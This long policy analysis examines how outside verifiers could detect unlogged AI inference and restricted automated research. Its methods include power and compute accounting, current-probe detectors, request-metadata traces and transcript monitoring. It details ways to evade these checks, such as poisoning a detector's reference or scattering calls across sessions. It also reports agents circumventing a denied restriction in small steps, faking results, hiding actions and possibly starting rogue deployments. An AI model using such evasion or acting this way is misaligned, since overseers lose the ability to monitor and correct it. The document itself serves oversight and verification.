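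If the log contains 1.5 million tokens per second of operation, it accounts for all the work, provided that utilisation was 30 percent. If utilisation was 35 percent, the chips processed another 250,000 tokens per second that aren't in the log. Counting output alone, that would be enough for 5,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. An error of one percentage point could hide 1,000 agents. Compute accounting could therefore catch a developer that left a third of its inference out of the log, but it would probably miss a small fleet of research agents.

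The verifier also has to separate cached tokens from fresh ones. In the earlier example of a 100-step session, a developer that reported every prompt token as freshly processed could claim about 55 times as much prompt processing as its chips had done. Recomputing the completions might not expose this, because the model gives much the same answer with or without the cache.

Real services usually generate fewer tokens than the formula suggests, because their chips spend much of the time waiting for memory. The engine has to read the model's weights again for each new token, and each read serves only the requests in the same batch.

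Suppose a chip can read 3 trillion bytes per second and stores each weight in one byte. Each weight it reads is good for two operations per request, so with 20 requests in the batch the memory can supply enough data for

3 × 10¹² × 2 × 20 = 1.2 × 10¹⁴

operations per second. That is only 12 percent of the chip's 10¹⁵. At this rate, the 1,000 chips would generate 600,000 tokens per second instead of 1.5 million. The batch would need about 167 requests to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Agents make this harder to reach, because the engine also has to read each request's own key-value cache, and a long prompt has a large one. Prompt processing uses the arithmetic units much better, so a service's overall utilisation depends on its mix of reading and writing.

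A verifier who measured only arithmetic would find most of this chip's capacity unaccounted for and couldn't tell whether it had been idle or had done other work. The verifier would have to consider memory too. Cankaya suggests simulating how the declared work would occupy a chip's memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic units, then comparing the simulation with the number of tokens produced. He knows of others working on this but cites no published results.

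Hidden calls would add the least compute in a batch that isn't full, because the engine is already reading the weights for the logged requests. Exact recomputation might expose them. The results would match only if the developer had recorded the true batch size, and the verifier could then ask for every request in that batch.

### How much work a power reading can rule out

A verifier could measure activity with its own meter on the power supply, without relying on the developer's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so total energy use should limit total work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight this limit is when the developer is trying to cheat.

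Energy use provides only a loose check on hidden work because the energy needed per operation varies. In measurements on an Nvidia A100, 16-bit arithmetic took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the numbers involved. Multiplying zeros, for instance, takes little energy because few transistors have to switch. A developer could do its declared work with numbers that need little energy, let the verifier assume they needed more, and use the difference for hidden work. Hidden operations could take as little as 0.51 picojoules each, in 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. The chip's idle power also varied by tens of watts, which gives a cheater more room to hide work.

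The table shows the largest amount of hidden work that a verifier couldn't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity in the declared format. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
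| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured transformer set-ups | 0.071 |
| The chip had work loaded throughout, so its idle power was never at its lowest | 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit arithmetic. These are worst cases that a real cheater might not achieve. But Kimpson and colleagues built a working attack that did hidden work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

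Gateway records would help most with the second row. To re-run the declared work, the verifier needs the details of that work, including the actual prompts and completions. It also needs the chip's clock speed, which the developer controls and which changes the resources each operation uses. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of the methods for checking clock speed are ready for use, and without one the limit stays at about 1. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about how a cheater would behave.

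Even the best case, 0.059, leaves enough computing capacity to run research agents. If that fraction held across 1,000 chips, it would equal 59 chips, and one earlier estimate put 1,000 agents on 48 H800s. The comparison is rough because the study measured individual A100s and doesn't extend the calculation to a whole facility.

### Recognising work by its electrical pattern

A meter may show what kind of work a chip did even if it can't measure how much. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover a small language model (168 million parameters) generating text, processing prompts, training or sitting idle.

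Kimpson treated token generation, prompt processing and idling as declared work and training as the hidden violation. He fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The verifier therefore doesn't have to predict how a cheater will disguise training. The detector examined current in five-second windows. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 percent of the windows from separate recordings of declared work exceeded it.

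On a later test, the detector flagged 0.6 percent of the windows of declared token generation (two of 340, each at the start of a run) and 0.1 percent of the idle windows. It also flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows for each of five disguises, including alternating training with inference, running both at once, and varying the timing of the training steps.

Kimpson then ran the detector as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised no false alarms during token generation, but that part of the test lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour per GPU. That would be unworkable in a large data centre. A much longer test is needed before anyone could rely on the detector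 to raise so few false alarms.

The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. When Kimpson made a reference from about four minutes of token generation on a single day, the detector flagged 29 percent of token generation on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. This reference was simpler and shorter than the main one, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the main results, but they suggest that a verifier should record over several days. The main reference was recorded that way, and token generation remained recognisable across all five days of recording.

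The developer can also corrupt the reference by training while the verifier records it. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold hid the hardest case completely and caused no false alarms that might have alerted the verifier. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with work that should trigger it. New services would also need new recordings. The detector flagged all prompt processing when Kimpson left it out of the reference.

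Fitting a probe to every GPU would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter for a whole facility could detect a large training run. Chips in such a run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls together. In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of tests. It looks for one dominant run and treats smaller ones as background, so it would probably miss the five-minute experiments that research agents launch.

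None of these tests involved unlogged inference. A hidden agent generates tokens in the same way as a logged one, so its current would probably resemble declared work and raise no alarm. The probe could still be useful when the log contains no calls. Kimpson found that a detector fitted only to token generation was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so idleness and token generation are easy to tell apart. If a server has no gateway records between two and four in the morning but its current has the pattern of token generation, the developer would need to explain the discrepancy. A careful cheater would avoid this check by running hidden agents only while the server was also answering logged calls.

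## What token counts, timings and model versions reveal without the text

A developer that won't let outsiders read its agents' prompts might still disclose the rest of each gateway record: who called, when, which model answered, and how many tokens went in and out. Companies that serve models to the public have released billions of such records, mainly to help engineers design faster systems. These records show that agents use models differently from people chatting. It is much less clear whether they could show what an agent was working on.

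### What the published traces contain

A trace is a log of real requests, usually with the text removed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from many companies. Since early 2024, the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average completion from about 150 to 400. Programming accounted for most of the growth in prompt length.

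*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) releases a year of requests to Chutes, a platform that hosts public models and customers' private ones. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies four months of requests to a global marketplace for computing power. *ServeGen* (2025) covers Alibaba's cloud service. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has released an hour of traffic under the name Mooncake.

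These traces mix agents' calls with those of every other kind of customer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead collected logs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from 43 developers doing their own research work.

| Trace | Size | Period | What the records include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Over 100 trillion tokens | About two years | Times, model, token counts, tool use, billing region |
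| Chutes | 6.12 billion requests | One year | Start and end, user, model, server, token counts |
| FineServe | 1.48 billion requests | Four months | Arrival time, model, token counts |
| ServeGen | 3.54 billion requests | Four months | Arrival time, user, token counts |
| Mooncake | 35,600 requests | One hour | Arrival time, token counts, fingerprints of blocks of each prompt |
| TraceLab | 357,161 model calls in 4,265 sessions | September 2025 to June 2026 | Times, developer, model, token counts, tool calls |

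A verifier could use Mooncake's fingerprints to find where two prompts contain the same text without reading it. None of the traces covers a frontier AI developer's internal traffic.

### The marks of an agent at work

The most distinctive pattern is a series of calls in which the prompt keeps growing. In TraceLab, the prompt was longer than the previous one in 99.6 percent of Claude Code's calls and 96.6 percent of Codex's.

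Nixon and colleagues used this growth to rebuild sessions from token counts alone. For each request, they looked at the same user's ten most recent unmatched requests to the same model. An earlier request could be the previous step only if its input and output tokens totaled less than the new request's input, and they chose the one whose total was closest to that input. In the invented autoresearch records, the first call's input and output total 22,020 tokens and the second call's input is 22,080, so the method would link the two without a session ID.

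The Chutes trace has no session IDs to check the links against, and the method could confuse two agents whose prompts are similar in length. It also loses track of a session when the scaffold shortens the history. Zhu and colleagues found that about 10 percent of sessions had at least one large reduction, in which the scaffold replaced a nearly full history with a summary.

A high share of cached input is another sign of an agent. The share was 95.7 percent in TraceLab and between 84.6 and 99.5 percent in the workloads that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured. It falls when an agent stops for a while and the server discards the stored results. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalysed the TraceLab data, found that the average cached share of a call was 96 percent after a gap of less than a minute, 70 percent after 5 to 15 minutes, and 17 percent after more than an hour. According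 to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), the share also depends on how engineers arrange their prompts. A low cached share is therefore weak evidence that a person was typing.

Agents also send far more text than they receive. TraceLab's sessions had about 294 input tokens for every output token, compared with 14 across the whole Chutes trace. Completions are often only a short command, and their median length was 214 tokens.

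Other services can have similar ratios. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure's published trace of a coding service averages 2,556 input tokens and 23 output tokens per request, or 111 to 1. Zhu and colleagues describe Azure's coding traffic as closer to autocompletion, in which a model suggests the next few words of code, than to an agent at work. Someone asking one question about a long document would produce an even higher ratio. The number of linked calls is better evidence of an agent, since *CacheWise* (2026) found that Claude Code sessions had orders of magnitude more turns than earlier traces.

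The length of the pause between model calls suggests whether a tool was running or a person was replying. In TraceLab, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds and the median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes. But the two ranges overlap, because some tools run for minutes or hours. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of all tool calls but 85 percent of the time spent on tools. Codex can also move a slow command into the background and keep checking on it, which turns one long pause into many short ones.

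Parallel sessions appear as requests that arrive too close together for one agent to have sent them in turn. On Chutes, about half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one. The median model response in TraceLab took 5.7 seconds, so a single agent waiting for each answer could hardly have sent requests that quickly. But a "user" on Chutes may be an application with thousands of customers. A company's gateway could avoid this problem by giving each agent its own key.

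Activity at night is harder to interpret from public data. Traffic on Chutes fell overnight and at weekends, while Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in requests because their platform has customers around the world. Night activity would be easier to interpret at a company whose researchers all work in one time zone, but batch evaluations and scheduled jobs run at night too. Many coding agents also stop soon after their users do. In TraceLab, agents worked for an average of 4.3 minutes on each request from a person, and waiting for people took up 92 percent of total session time, so an agent that kept working until morning would stand out.

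A developer could remove much of the guesswork by disclosing a few more fields. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) proposes identifying agents from the tools listed in a request, links to earlier requests, and a fingerprint of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text). A request that includes tool definitions almost certainly comes from an agent. The paper is about routing requests efficiently, so its authors had no reason to consider callers who disguise themselves.

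### Telling AI research from other software work

None of these studies tries to identify AI research from metadata, and there seems to be no published test of whether it can be done. The OpenRouter and FineServe studies offer indirect evidence that it would be hard. Both had billions of metadata records, yet both sorted requests by subject using classifiers that read a sample of prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the token counts of ten kinds of task. Most outputs were under 300 tokens whatever the task. The typical output grew with the length of the input up to a point and then shrank in programming, science, finance, health, commerce and law, but hardly changed with input length in role-play, creative writing and social conversation. Token counts could therefore help separate technical work from conversation, but would be much less useful for separating one technical subject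 from another.

The input lengths varied more by subject. Programming prompts were spread smoothly around a typical length, while science, law and finance prompts clustered at a few lengths. These clusters could come from a few large customers who reuse the same template. If so, a classifier trained on these lengths would learn to recognise those customers and might fail at another company.

TraceLab is more relevant because the developers in its trace were researchers building and testing computer systems, and the team studies how to serve language models. Some of this work might count as AI research under a broad definition. But Claude Code's three most common tools ran shell commands, read files and edited files, much as they would for any programmer. TraceLab also has no comparison group of ordinary software engineers, so we can't tell which patterns in the trace come from research.

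Training runs might provide a better clue. In the autoresearch example, 5 minutes and 18 seconds passed between the first completion and the next prompt while the model trained. An agent that repeated this experiment all night would pause for about the same time after each change. A long software test could produce similar pauses, but a verifier could compare them with the records of the system that assigns accelerators to jobs. If training jobs started just after one completion and ended just before the next prompt, night after night, an agent was probably launching them.

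Together, the two sets of records could identify training runs that agents had designed, which neither set could do alone. But they wouldn't show whether the research was restricted, because an agent improving a spam filter and an agent looking for a better way to train frontier models could leave the same pattern.

#### What names and model versions add

Knowing who made the calls narrows the search considerably. Long agent sessions deserve more attention if their API key belongs to the team training the company's next model than if it belongs to the payroll department. The verifier can check who uses the key against staff lists and interviews. Even then, not every session on that key will be model research, because the same team's agents will also fix dashboards and write documentation.

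Project labels are more specific but easier to falsify. Gateways such as LiteLLM let operators tag requests with a team or type of work. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used similar labels on OpenRouter to divide token use between applications without reading any prompts, but only for applications that had agreed to be listed. A developer that wanted to hide restricted research could give it the label of a permitted project. Including the labels in the developer's commitments would at least prevent later changes.

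Calls to an unreleased checkpoint rule out ordinary customers. If the record identifies the checkpoint reliably, they also show when the company began using the model internally and which teams adopted it. But engineers call unreleased checkpoints to test them as well as to work with them. Thousands of short, unrelated calls in an hour, then no more, would suggest an evaluation, while weeks of long sessions from a research team would suggest that the team was using the model as a research agent. An agent could also do restricted research with a model that is already public.

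#### A test that would settle the question

A useful test of a classifier would start with agent sessions from several organisations. The people who ran the sessions would label each one as AI research, ordinary software work, or other research with long computing jobs, such as climate simulation. Sessions in all three categories would need to use the same agents and models, or the classifier might learn to recognise those instead of the type of work.

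The testers would remove the text, train a classifier on data from some teams, and test it on data from other teams and later months. They would start with token counts and timings, then add caller identity, project labels and checkpoints one at a time to see how much each helped. Finally, they would ask engineers to disguise research sessions by adding delays, padding prompts or splitting the work between keys. TraceLab's public release has the token counts, times and pseudonyms for such a test, but labels and comparison groups would have to be added.

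The results would have to account for how rare restricted research is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 agent sessions contain it, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 18 restricted sessions and 49 innocent ones, so only 27 percent of the flagged sessions would contain restricted research. That could be good enough for deciding which prompts to inspect, but not for accusing a developer of a violation.

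### Why total tokens are a poor measure of research

Instead of classifying sessions, a verifier might track the total number of tokens that research agents use. If that total doubled in a year, the agents would not necessarily have done twice as much research. The total depends heavily on which tokens the developer counts, as the TraceLab sessions show.

| What is counted | Tokens in the same sessions |
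|---|---|
| All input and output | 55.1 billion |
| Input not read from the cache, plus output | 2.5 billion |
| New input after each session's first call, plus output | 0.6 billion |
| Output alone | 0.19 billion |

The first figure is almost 300 times the last, and most of the difference is repeated history. Leaving out cached tokens only partly solves the problem, because the server must process old text again whenever it has discarded the stored results. Zhu and colleagues found that only 19 percent of the input that missed the cache was new. In a simplified calculation, they also found that keeping the stored results for an hour instead of a minute cut the tokens that needed fresh processing from 18.9 times the minimum to 1.8 times. A developer could therefore report a tenfold drop in uncached tokens while its agents did the same work.

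A model update can have a similar effect. Codex's previous completion usually counted as cached input at the next step with GPT-5.4, but as uncached input with GPT-5.5.

Reasoning tokens make output counts hard to compare over time. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the growth in OpenRouter's completions to reasoning, and reasoning tokens made up 41 percent of Codex's output in TraceLab. A model that thinks for longer may produce better research, or it may use more tokens to reach the same answer. On Chutes, however, the median output per request fell over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Agents may have contributed, because they divide one task into many short completions.

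Agents use tokens even while they wait. About a quarter of the Codex tool calls for which Zhu and colleagues had full timings used a tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish. Each such call typically takes only about 40 output tokens, but the agent must resend its whole history. At Codex's median prompt of about 116,000 tokens, checking on a training run ten times would add about 1.16 million input tokens and 400 output tokens to the log. Retries also raise the count, since an agent that abandons a failed approach after 100 steps and starts again may use twice as many tokens to get one result.

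Cheaper tokens could raise the total as well, since the same budget buys more of them. In the OpenRouter study, a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But the study compared models on an open market, so it is weak evidence of what a research team would do if its own costs halved. The team might run ten attempts at a problem instead of five, without necessarily producing twice as many findings.

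A team's token use may even fall as its research speeds up, for example if a better model solves a problem in 20 steps where the old one needed 100. A legal cap on tokens would encourage this by giving developers more reason to get as much research as possible out of each token.

Token totals are more informative when little else has changed. If a team uses the same agent, checkpoint and cache settings for two months and its output and uncached input both triple, a verifier has good reason to ask why. Developers could make such comparisons possible by reporting cached input, uncached input, reasoning and other output separately for each checkpoint, along with the number of sessions and the number of training jobs agents launched. The number of training jobs may track the amount of experimental work more closely than tokens do, but developers would also have to report the size of each job.

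## What developers have learned from their agents' prompts and completions

Token counts and timings rarely show what an agent was working on, but AI companies also hold the text of their agents' sessions. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements of how much research their agents do and described systems that read agents' sessions for signs of misbehaviour. This work is the closest anyone has come to testing what a verifier might do with complete gateway records, although some of the evidence comes from sources other than model calls, such as Slack messages and code history.

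Agents write far more text than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Developers therefore use models, usually their own, to do most of the reading.

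### Measuring how much research agents do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, carries out. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

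The grades use a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains AL3 and AL4. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

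The rise is large, but the 26 percent is sensitive to how the judge interprets "close human direction". At least 64 percent of the work was at AL3, so a slightly looser interpretation could have produced a much higher figure. Using one Claude model to check another doesn't remove errors that both share. The index also depends on what employees wrote down, and neither news report mentions gateway records or agent transcripts among its sources. Anthropic calls the index a prototype. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company thinks other developers could reproduce it with third-party validation. A validator with gateway records could pull the sessions for a category graded AL4 and count how often a person stepped in.

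OpenAI measured its agents' activity more directly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. A researcher who kept four agents running for a little over six hours a day would reach the same ratio, whatever the agents achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

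OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' tokens by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, technical help and experiment monitoring notably so, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI must have used the text of the sessions, or something derived from it, because a token count alone doesn't show the phase.

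To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may overstate the success rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents do best where progress is easy to verify and much worse where they need strategic judgement.

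OpenAI doesn't say which system recorded this. It could have been a gateway, the coding agents' own logs, or both. The figures cover "most, but not all" of the agents' use because researchers' tools change quickly.

Developers can also study their agents' work through code history, the saved record of changes to a company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is doubtful because a model can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

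Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March, and gentic.news reports that the median respondent estimated about four times their usual output with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic report, warns that it is hard to get calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic also used session text to compare its models' judgement with that of human researchers. In November 2025 its best model chose a better next step than the researcher in 51 percent of cases, and by April 2026 a newer model did so in 64 percent. These figures depend heavily on how the raters decided which step was better.

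| Measure | Where the data came from | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of research that Claude leads | Work records, Slack and other documents | Claude, then a separate Claude judge |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays | Agents' running time; recording system not disclosed | No rating needed |
| OpenAI: tokens by research phase | Coding agents' tokens; recording system not disclosed | Not disclosed |
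| OpenAI: task success | Agents' sessions; recording system not disclosed | An AI agent |
| Anthropic: merged code | Code history | No rating needed |
| Anthropic: change in output | Survey of 130 research staff | The staff themselves |

None of these measures separates permitted from restricted research. OpenAI's publication does show what happened when the company restricted one of its models, though the evidence comes from records of GPU use. On 7 August, the company limited its new model, Astra, to higher-security research environments. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. An increase in the allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of that fall. A verifier who watched only the restricted model would have seen a steep decline in research, even though most of the computing capacity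 had moved to other models.

Outsiders with extensive access have also struggled to interpret the evidence. Anthropic let METR see confidential information about its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the commentator thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on how to interpret it.

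### Monitoring agents at work

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model receives the whole conversation: the instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity, and people review the suspicious cases. The delay is a weakness if the aim is to stop an agent before it does damage, but it would hardly matter to an auditor.

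In five months the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and no real session reached the highest level. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately and some they hadn't. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

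Anthropic's September publication describes a similar arrangement with an extra layer. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and that month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person, Mint reports.

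Both companies built these monitors to catch agents that break rules or exceed their instructions, so the monitors aren't designed to flag an agent that carries out restricted research as its user asked. A developer would have to add restricted research as a new category, as Scher proposes, and test it separately. Most of the system for collecting, reading and escalating sessions could stay the same.

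#### How much the monitors cover

In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of traffic fell outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. But in October METR estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of internal traffic from agents running on models of GPT-5.5's class and above was subject to monitoring. METR's estimate appears in The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость, позволявшую ИИ-агентам скрыть от наблюдения*, a Russian report based on Reuters.

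The two figures may not contradict each other, since they cover different months and perhaps different kinds of use. But if even 6 percent of traffic was unmonitored, that is at least 60 times the share OpenAI had given seven months earlier. The newest models are also the ones that would matter most under a rule on automated research. A verifier should therefore ask for recent coverage figures for each model, and ask how the developer counted the traffic it doesn't monitor.

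METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) compared evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In the terms used here, this would be unlogged inference arranged by the agents themselves. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it robust against a serious effort to find and shut it down.

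METR's executive summary gives no coverage percentages. Its later *Progress Report* describes the companies' monitoring as variable in quality, though it had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. Embedded testing at Anthropic also found gaps, as did METR's later work at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its working safeguards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases faking results or hiding what they had done.

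The terms of METR's access limit what the report can show. Companies could redact confidential information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so the report is of little use for judging which one monitors its agents best. METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026. METR's October work on OpenAI's monitoring and its November assessment of Anthropic each covered one company.

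Even when most calls are logged, monitoring may read only a few of them. rud.is (2026), in a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, notes that monitoring on one part of the company's systems sampled only 0.2 percent of activity. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened there. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents. It is also building controls on internal inference so that employees can't accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards. These controls would address some of the ordinary unlogged inference that test servers create.

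Keeping the text also lets a developer check later for problems that its monitoring missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and outside contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting had disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. It was still possible to look for problems only because the raw transcripts existed, since a log of the classifiers' results without the text would have been useless.

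### Finding 1,000 calls among ten million

Suppose a developer's models receive ten million calls a day, and 1,000 of them concern restricted research. A classifier catches 90 percent of the restricted calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 900 + 99,990 ≈ 100,900

calls, of which 900 are real. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, the developer would have to employ more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one innocent call in 11,000.

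A second classifier could filter out false alarms, but two language models are likely to misread the same calls. If the second had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 810 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. If it repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, it would keep 20,000 of them, and only 4 percent of the remaining flags would be correct.

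Anthropic ran a search on this scale in 2026, when it looked for cyber evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Its first review covered 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent) for closer review, and found the January incident only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A connection to an outside computer is also a fairly definite event to search for, much more so than restricted research would be.

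#### Sessions and projects

Agents' calls come in sessions, and several weak signs in one session can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the ten million calls form 100,000 sessions of 100 calls each, and the 1,000 restricted calls make up ten whole sessions. A restricted session then sets off about 90 alarms, and an innocent one sets off about one. If the developer reviews only sessions with at least ten alarms, it will almost certainly find all ten restricted sessions. If false alarms occur independently, the developer will review an innocent session about once every four months.

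In practice, false alarms will cluster within sessions. An agent that is training a spam filter may write about learning rates and loss curves for hours, and a classifier that misclassifies one of its calls will probably misclassify the rest. If clustering were complete, so that every call in 1 percent of innocent sessions raised an alarm, about 1,000 innocent sessions a day would need review alongside the restricted ones. That is still much less work than checking 100,900 separate calls, and a reviewer who can read the whole session has a better chance of understanding it.

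Not every record system lets a reader follow whole sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, when Anthropic studied how people use agents in February 2026, it could follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, but could see only single tool calls from customers of its public API. If a gateway received calls without session identifiers, a verifier would similarly see only separate calls, unless the verifier could link them through the repeated text in each prompt.

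Someone can hide restricted work by spreading it over many sessions. If the same 1,000 calls were spread over 1,000 sessions, each session would set off about two alarms on average, compared with one for an innocent session, and a threshold of ten would miss them all. Agents sometimes split up work without being told to. Tarre describes an agent that was denied access to something and then tried to get around the restriction in small steps, none of which looked obviously problematic. OpenAI's monitor found this case, but it had the whole conversation to read.

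Grouping calls by project can reveal some of the cheating that is missed when the calls are split up. Suppose the scattered calls all concern one codebase, on which agents make 10,000 calls in total. The project would set off about 990 alarms, compared with 100 for an innocent project of that size. The text of the calls helps with the grouping because the same file names, code and experimental results recur from session to session. A careful cheater could use separate codebases and credentials, but would have to combine the pieces at some point, for example in the script for a training run. A verifier could start there and work backwards.

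Disguise, unlike scattering, makes each call harder to recognise. If innocent-sounding language lowered the classifier's catch rate from 90 to 20 percent, the scattered project would set off 290 alarms instead of 990. It would still stand out from an innocent project, but far less clearly, especially if false alarms clustered.

### Whether the text shows that research is restricted

Even a perfect reader can recognise restricted research only if the rule defines it by what appears in the text. The prompts and completions in the autoresearch example could come from a student's project or from a test of a method that a developer plans to use in its next frontier model. Applying a ban on research "likely to advance frontier capabilities" would depend on knowing how the result will be used, and those plans may have been discussed only in a meeting or not shared with anyone.

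More specific rules, such as a ban on designing new training methods or on experiments with models above a certain size, would be easier to check because they refer to things that often appear in code and instructions. Detailed lists of research tasks like the one behind Anthropic's index could help define such categories. The definitions would also need examples of borderline cases, because an engineer might fix a data loader for a permitted model and later use it for a prohibited one.

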